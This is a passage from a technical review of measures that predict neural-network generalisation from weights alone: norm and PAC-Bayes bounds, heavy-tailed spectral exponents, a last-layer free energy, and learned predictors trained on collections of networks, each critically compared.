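Zhang and Louis contrast the path norm with two measures from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a randomly chosen predictor rather than the error of a single network. The parameter-space version compares the size of the weights with the amount of random noise they can tolerate:

√((‖w‖² / 4σ² + ln(n/δ) + 10) / n)

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. The noise level σ is the largest that keeps average training error at or below 10%, so finding it requires the training data.

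The marginal-likelihood bound uses the architecture and the training data but not the trained weights. It depends on P, the probability that a network of that architecture with random weights would label every training example correctly. For a task with two classes, the error ε of a function drawn at random from those that fit the data satisfies, with high probability,

−ln(1 − ε) < (ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ₁) + ln(1/δ₂)) / (n − 1)

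where δ₁ and δ₂ are small allowed chances of failure. If the labels are random, P is about 2⁻ⁿ, because there are 2ⁿ ways to label the examples. For large n the right-hand side is then close to ln 2, which gives a ceiling of about 50%, the error of a coin flip. If the architecture favours functions that resemble the true one, P is larger and the ceiling is lower.

The differences are clearest in an experiment with ResNet-50 and 10,000 MNIST images. The researchers trained the network on intact images and on images whose pixels they had shuffled at random. They shuffled the training and test data separately, which left nothing useful to learn.

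| Images | Optimiser | Test error | Path norm | Parameter-space measure | Marginal-likelihood bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | SGD | 2.2% | 2,980 | 15.4 | 10.1% |
| Intact | Adam | 1.6% | 0.17 | 4.5 | 10.1% |
| Shuffled | SGD | 46.0% | 117 | 13.8 | 50.4% |
| Shuffled | Adam | 43.7% | 0.08 | 4.2 | 50.4% |

The path norm differs by a factor of 17,000 between optimisers, and for each optimiser it is larger for the network that learned the task than for the one that performs near chance. The parameter-space measure changes only about threefold with the optimiser, but it is also slightly lower when shuffling destroys the signal. This measure is the sharpness-type bound that gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Its values here are also far above 1, and an error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative.

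The marginal-likelihood bound rises from 10.1% to 50.4%, close to the actual change in error. A bound of 10.1% corresponds to a P of roughly 10⁻⁴⁵⁰, which is far larger than 2⁻ⁿ, about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ for 10,000 examples. In tests on 19 architectures and five image datasets, Valle-Pérez and Louis found that the bound followed the difficulty of the data, the size of the training set and differences between architectures.

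However, the bound is the same for any two networks with the same architecture and training set, including networks trained with different optimisers, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. A probability like 10⁻⁴⁵⁰ is too small to estimate by sampling networks, so the researchers approximate it with a Gaussian process, which models infinitely wide random networks and therefore also removes any effect of width. Zhang and Louis accept these limits and use the bound as a reference for testing other measures. The bound compares architectures and datasets, whereas norms are supposed to distinguish individual trained networks.

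### Where norms rank networks correctly

Norms have predicted generalisation well in experiments that change the data and keep the architecture and training method fixed. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks on parts of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. All four norms they tested, divided by the margin, were higher for random labels, and the difference grew with the number of examples. Capacity theory predicts this because a network has to memorise each random label separately. In another experiment, every network fitted the same 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. More random labels led to higher test error and larger norms. Zhang and Louis later found reversals under label noise, which suggests that such results depend on the optimiser and learning rate.

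The best evidence on changes in hyperparameters comes from the 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues. Its networks had nearly equal training loss, which roughly equalises the scale of their outputs. The table gives ψ for each setting.

| Setting varied | Path norm | Sum of squares | Distance from initialisation | Frobenius-to-spectral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.252 | 0.236 | −0.317 | 0.563 |
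| Dropout | 0.270 | −0.516 | −0.833 | 0.351 |
| Learning rate | 0.049 | 0.174 | −0.718 | 0.744 |
| Depth | 0.934 | 0.330 | 0.526 | −0.898 |
| Optimiser | 0.153 | 0.187 | −0.214 | 0.326 |
| Weight decay | 0.338 | 0.124 | −0.669 | 0.665 |
| Width | 0.178 | −0.170 | −0.166 | −0.053 |
| Average (Ψ) | 0.311 | 0.052 | −0.341 | 0.243 |

The path norm's score is positive in every row, but much of its average comes from depth. Without depth, the average is 0.21, so about 60% of pairs are in the right order. Its score is close to zero for learning rate and low for the optimiser, even in this controlled setting, which makes the failures that Zhang and Louis found less surprising. Its result for dropout is uncertain because the study's appendix gives −0.190 instead of 0.270. The other two norms do badly on dropout, probably because raising the dropout rate enlarges the weights while reducing the gap.

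Comparisons of norms are most reliable when the networks share their data, optimiser and learning rate, and have reached the same training loss. Another option is to control the norm during training. *Shallow ReLUˢ Networks in Lᵖ-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) adds the path norm to the training loss as a penalty and derives upper bounds on the error of the resulting networks. With such a penalty, a larger path norm lowers the total loss only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty, so the norm depends less on when training stopped.

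The measure in the last column of the table divides each layer's squared Frobenius norm by its squared spectral norm and adds the results over the layers. It requires no data. Each ratio depends on how the layer's stretching is spread over different directions, so multiplying the whole layer by a nonzero number leaves it unchanged. The measure scores 0.744 for learning rate, where the path norm is almost useless, and does better than the path norm on every setting except depth and width. It predictably fails on depth, because each extra layer adds a term to the sum, while the deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps. In the tests by Zhang and Louis, a ratio of this kind typically varied by only 14% between networks with similar errors. Rescaling a single unit can still change the ratio. In the earlier example with two hidden units, the first layer's ratio drops from 2 to 1.01.

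## The shape of weight spectra

The weight spectrum of a weight matrix W is the set of eigenvalues of WᵀW, each of which is the square of the factor by which W stretches inputs in one direction. The Frobenius-to-spectral ratio is a simple measure of the spectrum's shape, because the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the eigenvalues and the squared spectral norm is the largest of them. Charles Martin, Michael Mahoney and their colleagues have proposed predictors that use more of the spectrum, in particular how quickly eigenvalues thin out towards the largest. These predictors need no data and have ranked some collections of networks better than norms do, but several of these successes have not carried over to other collections or to newer weights.

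### Fitting the tail

In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) use the following procedure, which the free program WeightWatcher carries out.

1. Take the weight matrix W of each layer. A convolutional layer with k × k filters gives k² separate matrices.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW.
3. Choose the eigenvalue λmin where the tail starts. The program tries different starting points and keeps the one with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the fitted and the actual cumulative distribution.
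4. Fit a power law to the tail, so that the density of eigenvalues at x is proportional to x^(−α). For n eigenvalues in the tail, the standard estimate of the tail exponent is

   α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ / λmin)

5. Average α over the layers.

A small α means a heavy tail, in which the largest eigenvalues lie far above the rest. Weighted alpha multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue before averaging over the L layers:

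weighted alpha = (1/L) Σ α · log₁₀ λmax

Suppose a layer has eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the tail starts at 1. Their natural logarithms add up to 4.16, so α = 1 + 4/4.16 ≈ 1.96, and weighted alpha is 1.96 × log₁₀ 8 ≈ 1.77. Doubling W multiplies every eigenvalue by four. This leaves α at 1.96, because α depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues, but raises weighted alpha to about 2.95. In a ReLU network, halving another layer's weights would restore the original function, but the two changes in weighted alpha would cancel only if both layers had the same α.

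The estimate of α also depends on where the tail starts. If it began at 2 instead of 1, α would be 2.44. Later work often uses the Hill estimator, which does not count the threshold eigenvalue and gives 1.72 for a tail starting at 1. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, so each one affects α less. Even so, Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, call the fitting "very finicky" and recommend inspecting plots as well. In some of the layers they examined, a wide range of starting points gave similarly poor fits. They also exclude layers with an α of 8 or more from the average.

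### Why a heavy tail might indicate a good network

The eigenvalues of a large random matrix, such as W before training, follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has a sharp upper edge. As a network learns, its weights come to depend on one another, and some eigenvalues move well beyond that edge.

According to Martin and Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, training itself regularises the network, without an added penalty, and the tail reflects what the network has learned. In physics, power laws often appear in systems whose parts are correlated over many scales. By analogy, a smaller α should mean that a layer has captured correlations at more scales, for instance between distant pixels as well as neighbouring ones. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that "scale" is less well defined for images and text than for physical systems.

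*SETOL* (2025), a later development of the theory, restricts the claim that a smaller α is better to values between about 2 and 6. It treats 2 as a critical value, below which a layer should have much more difficulty taking in further information. Above 6, the fit is unreliable, and Martin and colleagues interpret such a value as a sign that the layer is undertrained.

This theory can conflict with the norm bounds. A heavier tail often comes with a larger λmax and so a larger spectral norm, which raises those bounds on generalisation error.

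### Published image classifiers and GPT models

Martin and colleagues tested the measures on networks that other people had trained and published with their accuracies. Their main results cover four series of image classifiers. The table gives Kendall's τ between each measure and accuracy, where −1 is the best possible score.

| Series | Networks | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
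|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | −0.79 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

(Six networks without ties cannot produce a τ of −0.79 or −0.93. Both values fit the eight VGG networks that the paper names beside its plot.)

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. A measure unrelated to accuracy would put four networks in the right order by chance one time in 24. In the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet series, the shallowest network is also the least accurate and the deepest the most accurate, so any measure that changes steadily with depth will rank them well. The norms did as well as weighted alpha on ResNet and DenseNet. Weighted alpha has a clear advantage in ranking only on the 19 ResNet-1K networks.

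Martin and colleagues also surveyed more than 400 networks, but their summary covers only 108. They included only architectures that had at least five networks and for which the measures were already positively correlated with test error. The correlation requirement excludes the failures a user would most need to know about. The summary also reports mean values of τ near 3.8, although τ cannot exceed 1, so these values cannot be used to compare the measures.

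Their comparison of language models is more informative because it includes a bad one. According to Martin and colleagues, OpenAI trained the original GPT on deficient data, while GPT-2 small has the same architecture but had more and better data. Weighted alpha is 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT-2 small, which wrongly ranks GPT as the better model. The norms give the same wrong ranking. Some of GPT's layers have abnormally small spectral norms, which the paper calls scale collapse, and this affects weighted alpha because it multiplies alpha by log λmax.

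The plain average of α ranks GPT and GPT-2 small correctly. Some layers in GPT have exponents as high as 12, while none in GPT-2 small exceeds about 6. Weighted alpha works better among the larger GPT-2 models. It falls as the models improve, from 9.74 for the medium model to 7.67 for the large and 7.17 for the XL, whereas average α hardly changes (3.82, 3.97 and 3.81). Martin and colleagues therefore recommend α for telling poorly trained models from good ones and weighted alpha for ranking good ones. Someone with only the weights has to decide which case applies before choosing a measure.

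### Size and shape in the contest networks

The 2020 contest supplied a better test, because its networks vary separately in depth and in training settings. Martin and Mahoney reanalysed about 150 of these networks, from Tasks 1 and 2. They sorted the networks into ten groups, each with a single depth, so that networks in the same group differ mostly because of batch size, dropout and weight decay. The table gives the average τ between each measure and test accuracy within these groups. A negative value again means a measure works as intended.

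| Measure | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log spectral norm | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| α | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| Weighted alpha | 0.11 | −0.53 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of the fit | −0.22 | −0.66 |

In all ten groups of networks of equal depth, more accurate networks tended to have a smaller α, as heavy-tail theory predicts, and a larger spectral norm, contrary to norm theory. Pooling the Task 2 networks across depths reverses both trends, another case of Simpson's paradox. Martin and Mahoney conclude that size measures suit large changes in architecture and shape measures suit changes in training settings. In Task 1, however, pooling reverses neither trend, so the spectral norm trend contradicts norm theory even across depths.

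Martin and Mahoney argue that weighted alpha works because each factor corrects the other. That fits Task 2, where the reversal disappears. In Task 1, among networks of equal depth, weighted alpha's average τ is slightly in the wrong direction, and in one group τ is 0.70 in the wrong direction. Martin and Mahoney suspect that many Task 1 networks are overtrained, since their test accuracy falls as training accuracy approaches 100%. Overtraining may explain the Task 1 results, but a user would need the training data to detect it.

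In Task 2, the distance between the spectrum and the fitted power law predicted accuracy about as well as the exponent α did (last row of the table). The Task 2 networks may differ mainly in whether their spectra have a power-law tail at all, in which case the exact value of α adds little to the prediction.

### Language models

In Yang and colleagues' 360 translation networks, shape measures predicted translation quality better than size measures did. Quality here is the BLEU score, which measures how much a machine's translation overlaps with a human one.

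They also fitted an exponential, e^(−rx), and a truncated power law, x^(−β)e^(−rx), to the tail. The truncated power law behaves like a power law at first and then drops off faster. It helps where the spectrum has no clear power-law region, which in their experience usually means a fitted α above 4. Over the course of training, the exponential's rate r had the highest median rank correlation with BLEU, followed by the truncated power law's rate.

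Yang and colleagues class both rates as shape measures, but each rate also depends on the size of the weights. Doubling W multiplies the eigenvalues by four and so divides r by four. In these networks larger norms went with better translations, so r may predict translation quality partly because it falls as the weights grow.

The relationship also depends on how well each network was tuned. Among networks with the best learning rate and depth for their amount of data, heavier tails went with higher BLEU scores. Adding networks trained at very high learning rates reversed the overall trend. Yang and colleagues respond that the theory concerns well-trained networks. This is consistent with the theory's original claims, but the user still faces the same difficulty as with the two GPT models.

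They also tested the measures on 51 downloaded Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, from families such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5. They assumed that larger models in a family are better, without scoring them on a task, and checked whether each measure fell as size rose. Shape measures beat size measures on average, but none had a strong rank correlation with model size. Counting parameters would have scored close to perfectly, because the test treated larger models as better. In a finer set of small BERT models, the rate of the truncated law favoured wider models, which was correct under the same assumption, but it also wrongly favoured shallower ones.

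### Do weight spectra follow power laws?

Many distributions look straight over part of a log-log plot, so a fitted exponent does not show that the data follow a power law. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) tested for power laws in the dense layers of several image networks, including AlexNet and VGG19. It rejected a pure power law if the fit was poor or if a truncated power law fitted significantly better. Only the third dense layer of AlexNet passed.

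*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) reached a similar result on newer models, including a vision transformer, GPT-2 and Pythia-1B. Most likelihood-ratio tests comparing the power law with other distributions were inconclusive. The tests rarely favoured the power law, and when they did, the alternative was usually the exponential.

Supporters of the theory have moved in the same direction. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) notes that truncated power laws can describe weight spectra more informatively, and derives a new family of spectra for trained matrices. α may still be useful for prediction when a power law fits poorly, because α − 1 is the reciprocal of the average log distance of the tail eigenvalues from λmin, and that average might track accuracy whatever the distribution. But the physical interpretation of α is harder to defend without a power law.

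*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* also objects that such measures can change even when the network's function does not. For example, suppose four hidden ReLU units each have one incoming weight, each from a different input, and the squares of these weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Rescaling the units can bring all four weights to size 1 without changing the network's outputs. All four eigenvalues are then 1, so the spectrum no longer has a tail.

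#### Bias from the shape of the matrix

The proportions of a layer's weight matrix alone affect α. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, in which the eigenvalues of a random matrix, in standard units, lie between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)², where γ is the shorter side divided by the longer. A random square matrix therefore has eigenvalues from 0 to 4. The last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 is 512 × 100, and a random matrix of that size has eigenvalues from about 0.31 to 2.08. The narrower spectrum tends to give a larger α, so a well-trained layer of this kind can look undertrained.

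They correct the bias by cutting each matrix into overlapping blocks with one fixed aspect ratio, pooling the eigenvalues of the blocks, and fitting the tail to the pooled set. They test the correction mainly on a different use of α, deciding how strongly to prune each layer or how fast to train it. When they removed 80% of the weights of the language model LLaMA-7B with the SparseGPT method, the correction lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, from 96.0 to 79.4. In a harsher test on LLaMA-13B, perplexity fell from 2,029 to 414, which still leaves the model badly damaged. These gains suggest that the bias is real and worth removing, but they do not establish that corrected exponents rank whole networks by accuracy.

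### A free energy computed from the last layer

In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) look for a statistical reason why spectra should predict accuracy. They start with a marginal likelihood, as in the bound that Zhang and Louis used as a reference, but apply it only to the last layer.

The derivation splits the network into its last weight matrix W and its features, the numbers that enter the last layer. Let Φ hold the features of all the training examples, with one row per example, and let Y hold the m target outputs for each example. The network's outputs are then ΦW.

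1. Keep the features fixed and draw the last layer at random from a Gaussian distribution. The marginal likelihood is the probability of obtaining the targets Y, with a little noise allowed. Its negative logarithm is the Bayes free energy, and a lower value means that the features suit the task better. For squared loss it has two main parts, Tr(Yᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹Y) and ln det(ΦΦᵀ), with a small term added to ΦΦᵀ to make it invertible. The trace is small when the features line up with the targets. The determinant penalises features that could produce a wide variety of outputs.
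2. Assume that the trained network reproduces the targets exactly, so that ΦW = Y, and that W is the smallest matrix that does so. Assume also that the features of the training examples vary in only m directions, one per output.
3. Let the noise shrink to zero. The trace becomes Tr(WᵀW). The log determinant becomes −ln det(WᵀW) plus terms that are the same for every network trained on the same data, and these cancel in a comparison.

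After rescaling, what remains depends on the last layer's weights alone:

F = (λ/2m) Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) ln det(WᵀW) + ½ ln(2π/λ)

λ without a subscript sets how small the random weights in step 1 tend to be, and is not an eigenvalue. The first term of F penalises large eigenvalues and the second penalises small ones.

The value of λ that minimises F is one divided by the mean eigenvalue. Substituting it gives

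F = ½(1 + ln 2π) + ½ ln(arithmetic mean / geometric mean)

where both means are over the eigenvalues of WᵀW. For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, the arithmetic mean is 3.75 and the geometric mean 2.83. Half the log of their ratio is about 0.14, and the constant adds 1.42. Doubling W changes neither part.

The assumptions are strong, since most classifiers train with cross-entropy, which has no exact targets to reach. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that the features of all images in a class converge late in training, which would bring a classifier close to meeting the assumptions. Large language models usually do not fit their training data exactly. They also have more outputs than features, because each word or word fragment in the vocabulary needs an output. WᵀW then has zero eigenvalues and the formula fails, so Wilson and colleagues use WWᵀ instead. They acknowledge that this version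 does not strictly allow comparisons between models with different numbers of features, but models in the same language-model family usually differ in this number.

### Equal eigenvalues or heavy tails?

The arithmetic and geometric means are equal only when all the eigenvalues are equal, so at the best λ the free energy is lowest for a spectrum with no tail. This seems to contradict the claim in the paper's title.

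| Eigenvalues | α | Half the log ratio of means |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1.96 | 0.14 |
| 8, 12, 18, 27 | 2.64 | 0.05 |

The first layer looks better under heavy-tail theory because its α is close to 2, while the second looks better under the free energy because its eigenvalues are more even.

Wilson and colleagues use the family of spectra from *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, which has two main parameters, κ and β. Raising κ or lowering β on its own makes the tail heavier, so they call κ/β the heaviness. They prove that for each κ, one value of this ratio minimises the free energy, and that this minimum falls as κ rises. They present these results as support for heavy-tailed theory.

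The support is limited because the two theories use the same words to mean different things. Apart from a constant shift, κ/β is proportional to the mean eigenvalue, so it measures size as much as shape. If κ rises while κ/β stays fixed, β must also rise, which cuts the tail off sooner. The paper's formulas for the mean and second moment give a variance of γ(1 + 2/κ) times the squared mean, so the spectrum narrows as κ grows, and its limit is the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, the light-tailed spectrum of random weights.

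Wilson and colleagues discuss this limit in an appendix. They argue that random weights do not fit a difficult training set, and that among networks that do fit, the free energy favours the spectrum closest to Marchenko–Pastur. On this account, a trained network has a heavy tail because it had to learn something, and the best network departs from randomness only as much as the task requires. This view is coherent, but it does not explain why, of two networks that fit the data, the one with the smaller α should be better.

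### How well the free energy predicts accuracy

The largest test uses torchvision, a library of image classifiers trained on the ImageNet photographs. Wilson and colleagues report Spearman correlations, which, like Kendall's τ, compare rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. All three measures in the table should be lower for better networks, so negative correlations are successes.

| Networks | Free energy | Weighted alpha | α |
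|---|---|---|---|
| Older weights for ResNet, VGG and DenseNet | 0.48 | −0.87 | 0.54 |
| Current weights, without the two classes below | −0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The main figure of −0.71 excludes vision transformers and networks that use dropout just before the last layer. The free energy did not work for either group. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout prevents the last layer from developing the relevant correlations, and that a vision transformer does not divide cleanly into features and a last layer. Both explanations are conjectures they made after seeing the results. The failure on older weights also comes from dropout, which VGG uses just before its last layer. On those same weights, the free energy scored −0.90 within ResNet and −0.80 within DenseNet.

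Weighted alpha does worse in the table. It repeats its earlier success on the older weights, which Martin and colleagues also used, but its correlation has the wrong sign on the current ones. The change is clearest for the ResNets, whose correlation with weighted alpha went from −1.00 to −0.20 when torchvision's developers replaced the weights with ones from a better training recipe. Wilson and colleagues speculate that the new weights are over-regularised.

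#### Six sizes of language model

For language models, Wilson and colleagues report correlations of −0.66 for Pythia, a family of openly documented research models, and −0.77 for Qwen3.5. They measured accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions. They call the results strong evidence, but each correlation is based on six models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters for Pythia and from 2 billion to 397 billion for Qwen3.5.

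Six items can be ordered in 720 ways, and 63 of those orders give a correlation of −0.66 or lower. If the free energy were unrelated to accuracy, a correlation that low would occur about 9% of the time. For −0.77 or lower, the figures are 37 orders and about 5%. Agreement between the two families is better evidence than either result alone, but six points are too few to distinguish a moderate relationship from a strong one.

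The more serious gap is that the free energy is not compared with parameter count. Within a family, larger models are usually more accurate. If accuracy rises at every step in size, ranking models by parameter count gives a perfect correlation, which the free energy does not reach in either family. Developers nearly always publish the parameter count, and anyone with the weights can compute it. A fairer test would compare models of equal size that differ in their data or training.

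#### Where λ came from

Wilson and colleagues also measured the free energy during training. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its correlations with test error were above 0.92. In these runs, they used a fixed λ instead of computing it from the current weights. They set it to one divided by the mean eigenvalue at the epoch (a full pass through the training data) with the lowest test error.

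Choosing λ at the epoch of lowest test error brings test data into a measure meant to do without it, and largely determines where the free energy F reaches its minimum. With λ fixed and the shape of the spectrum unchanged, F is lowest when the mean eigenvalue equals 1/λ, and λ is defined so that this holds at the chosen epoch. In the image networks, κ stayed nearly constant while the size of the weights fell steadily, so F had to reach its minimum near that epoch. For the same reason, the finding that test error is lowest when κ/β reaches its predicted optimum is close to circular. When Wilson and colleagues recomputed λ from the weights at each epoch, the correlation for image networks was very poor. They list the need to tune λ afterwards as a limitation.

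This problem does not arise in the Pythia training runs, where both ways of choosing λ gave correlations of about 0.97 or higher for the 1-billion- and 12-billion-parameter models. But a language model's test error falls through most of training, so any quantity that also moves steadily in one direction will correlate with it, including the number of training steps. The result also depends on which weights one measures. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the matrices that control attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer relates words to one another, gave a strong correlation in the wrong direction in most layers.

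## Predictors trained on collections of networks

Researchers derived norms, tail exponents and the free energy from theory and then compared them with accuracy. They can instead learn a predictor by training many networks, recording each one's accuracy, and fitting a second model that maps weights to accuracy. These learned predictors rank new networks from the same collection very well, but their rankings can fall close to chance when the new networks are larger or start from different pretrained weights.

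### Building and applying a learned predictor

*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) treats this approach as part of a wider field that applies machine learning to collections of trained models. The procedure has five steps.

1. Train many networks with varied hyperparameters and measure the held-out accuracy of each one.
2. Turn each network into features, which can be the raw weights or a summary of them.
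3. On one part of the collection, fit a regression that minimises the squared difference between its output and the recorded accuracy.
4. Check the regression on the networks left out of step 3.
5. For a new network, compute the features and read off the predicted accuracy.

Step 5 needs no examples, but step 1 uses a training set and held-out labels for every network in the collection, which makes it by far the most demanding step. The fitted regression therefore depends on those data and may not hold for networks trained on other data or in another way.

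### The first large collection

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 30,000 small networks on each of four image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, and grey-scale versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Every network had three convolutional layers and a final dense layer, with 4,970 weights and biases in total. The researchers gave each network a different random combination of optimiser, learning rate, initialisation, dropout, weight penalty, activation function and training-set size, so that no test network had a near-copy among the networks used to fit the predictor.

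They fitted predictors on 15,000 networks per dataset and tested them on the rest. The table gives R² on grey-scale CIFAR-10 for gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

| Features | Numbers per network | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of all weights and biases pooled together | 7 | 0.914 |
| Hyperparameters | 7 | 0.934 |
| Size of each layer's weights and biases (ℓ2 norm) | 8 | 0.960 |
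| Weights and biases of the last layer | 170 | 0.969 |
| All weights and biases | 4,970 | 0.970 |
| Statistics of each layer | 56 | 0.984 |

The seven statistics are the mean, the variance, the minimum, the maximum and the three quartiles. Computing them separately for the weights and the biases of four layers gives 56 numbers. The regression works better with these than with the full list of weights, although the full list contains the same information. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that the regression cannot easily sort thousands of numbers to find their quartiles, and that a model with 56 features is easier to fit from 15,000 examples than one with 4,970.

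The relationship is far from linear. A linear model with a logistic output, given the same 56 statistics, reached only 0.727. This may help explain why eight layer norms predict accuracy so well here when single formulas built from norms often fail. The regression can treat each layer differently, and it learns the direction of each effect from the recorded accuracies instead of taking it from a theory.

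#### Other datasets

The researchers then applied each predictor, without refitting it, to the networks trained on the other three datasets. Kendall's τ between predicted and true accuracy was between 0.60 and 0.80, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 on the predictor's own dataset. The rankings carried over better than the accuracy estimates. Most of the MNIST networks were more than 60% accurate, while the best CIFAR-10 network in the transfer test reached about 55%. A predictor fitted to one collection therefore gave estimates on the wrong scale for the other.

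This is good evidence that some features of accurate networks do not depend on the dataset. But all four collections use the same architecture and range of hyperparameters, and a setting that ruins training on one dataset may well ruin it on another.

### Did training work, or does the network generalise?

The small networks did not overfit, even when they had only a tenth of the training examples. Their training accuracy T and held-out accuracy H were nearly equal throughout, so a predictor of H for these networks also predicts T, and the collection cannot be used to distinguish predicting one from predicting the other. Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledge that the collection is more likely to explain how networks train than how they generalise.

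Many of the networks had barely learned anything. On the three datasets with equally common classes, the most frequent accuracy was around 10%, which is chance. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, a similar optimiser, the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in the near-chance group and above 0.1 in the strong group. Biases started at zero in this collection, so a small value may simply mean that training had little effect on the last layer.

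Shuffling all the weights within each layer would ruin the performance of almost any good trained network, but it would not change any of the 56 statistics, so the predictor would give the shuffled copy the same predicted accuracy as the original. The predictor can reach an R² of 0.984 because ordinary training does not produce shuffled copies. It relies on regularities that training leaves in the weights and does not need to identify the function they compute.

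The test on larger networks allows a direct comparison with training accuracy. The researchers applied a predictor fitted to the small CIFAR-10 networks to 216 ResNets trained on colour CIFAR-10, some of which fitted their training data perfectly. The predictor used only 14 statistics of the last layer, because these exist for any architecture. The columns give the width of the ResNets, and the entries are values of τ.

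| Comparison | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and training accuracy | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Prediction and test accuracy | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Training accuracy and test accuracy | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The predictions are clearly better than chance despite the large change in architecture. At every width, they follow training accuracy more closely than test accuracy. The difference is largest for the widest networks, where training accuracy predicts test accuracy least well. One would expect this pattern if the predictor detects how well a network fitted its training data. Training accuracy ranks the ResNets better than the predictor does, but computing it requires the training examples.

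### Reordering the neurons

Raw weights have a further drawback as features. The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output of the network the same. This permutation symmetry is a function-preserving change, like the rescaling of ReLU units. For a hidden layer with incoming matrix W₁, bias b and outgoing matrix W₂, any permutation matrix P gives an equivalent network:

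W₁ → P W₁,  b → P b,  W₂ → W₂ Pᵀ

For example, the network 3 · max(0, 2x₁) + 5 · max(0, x₂) has incoming weights (2, 0) and (0, 1) and outgoing weights 3 and 5. Its weights, written as one list, are 2, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5. Swapping the two neurons changes the list to 0, 1, 2, 0, 5, 3. A regression on the raw list treats these as different networks and may predict different accuracies for them.

Each of the three convolutional layers in Unterthiner's networks has 16 filters, which can be put in 16! orders, so each network's weights can be written as about 10⁴⁰ equivalent lists. No collection could contain enough of these lists for a regression to learn from them that the order of the filters is irrelevant.

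Layer statistics solve this problem, but they discard too much information, since they also stay the same under shuffles that destroy the network. Graph metanetworks, which are networks that take another network as input, keep more of the structure.

1. Draw the input network as a graph, with a node for each neuron and an edge for each connection. Biases become features of the nodes and weights become features of the edges.
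2. Update each node from its neighbours and the edges that join them, using the same update rule for every neuron in a layer. Combine the incoming information by a sum or an average, which does not depend on order.
3. Repeat the update so that information travels further through the graph.
4. Combine all the nodes in a way that again ignores order, and compute the predicted accuracy from the result.

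Reordering the neurons within a layer only renumbers the graph's nodes, so the prediction stays the same. Shuffling the weights within a layer changes which neurons they connect, so it can change the prediction. The graph also needs labels for the layers, because swapping neurons between layers would change the function the network computes.

On small networks, this refinement has brought little improvement. In *Interfaces and Modules*, Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) collect results on a standard set of small CIFAR-10 networks. Seven symmetry-aware methods, including their own, score a τ between 0.922 and 0.941, and the highest scores come from a graph metanetwork that also accounts for the rescaling of units. Unterthiner and colleagues had already reached 0.93 with 56 layer statistics on their own collection of small CIFAR-10 networks. The predictor's architecture matters more when the networks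 are large or the collection is small.

### ResNets and vision transformers

A graph with a node for every neuron soon becomes too big to process. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) shrinks the graph by merging nodes. After one round of updates among individual neurons, the model pools each layer into a single node, and later pools layers into larger blocks. For a ResNet-18, this reduces the graph from 1.4 million edges to 50.

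They also built new collections, because the networks in earlier collections of large networks often differed only in their random seed. The ResNet collection has 1,600 training runs on CIFAR-10 with varied learning rates and weight decay. A second has 728 vision transformers, which are Transformers that classify images. The researchers made these by fine-tuning (further training) five pretrained networks on CIFAR-100. A third has 1,015 vision transformers of many shapes, with 2 to 86 million parameters.

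Each run contributes five checkpoints from different points in training, and all five stay in the same part of the split. The table gives τ between predicted and measured accuracy. "Layer statistics" is a learned predictor in the style of Unterthiner and colleagues, and "flat graph" is a graph metanetwork without pooling.

| Test networks | Layer statistics | Flat graph | Hierarchical graph |
|---|---|---|---|
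| ResNets from the same recipe | 0.837 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| The same, using a tenth of the networks for fitting | 0.677 | 0.744 | 0.860 |
| Vision transformers from familiar pretrained networks | 0.877 | 0.804 | 0.929 |
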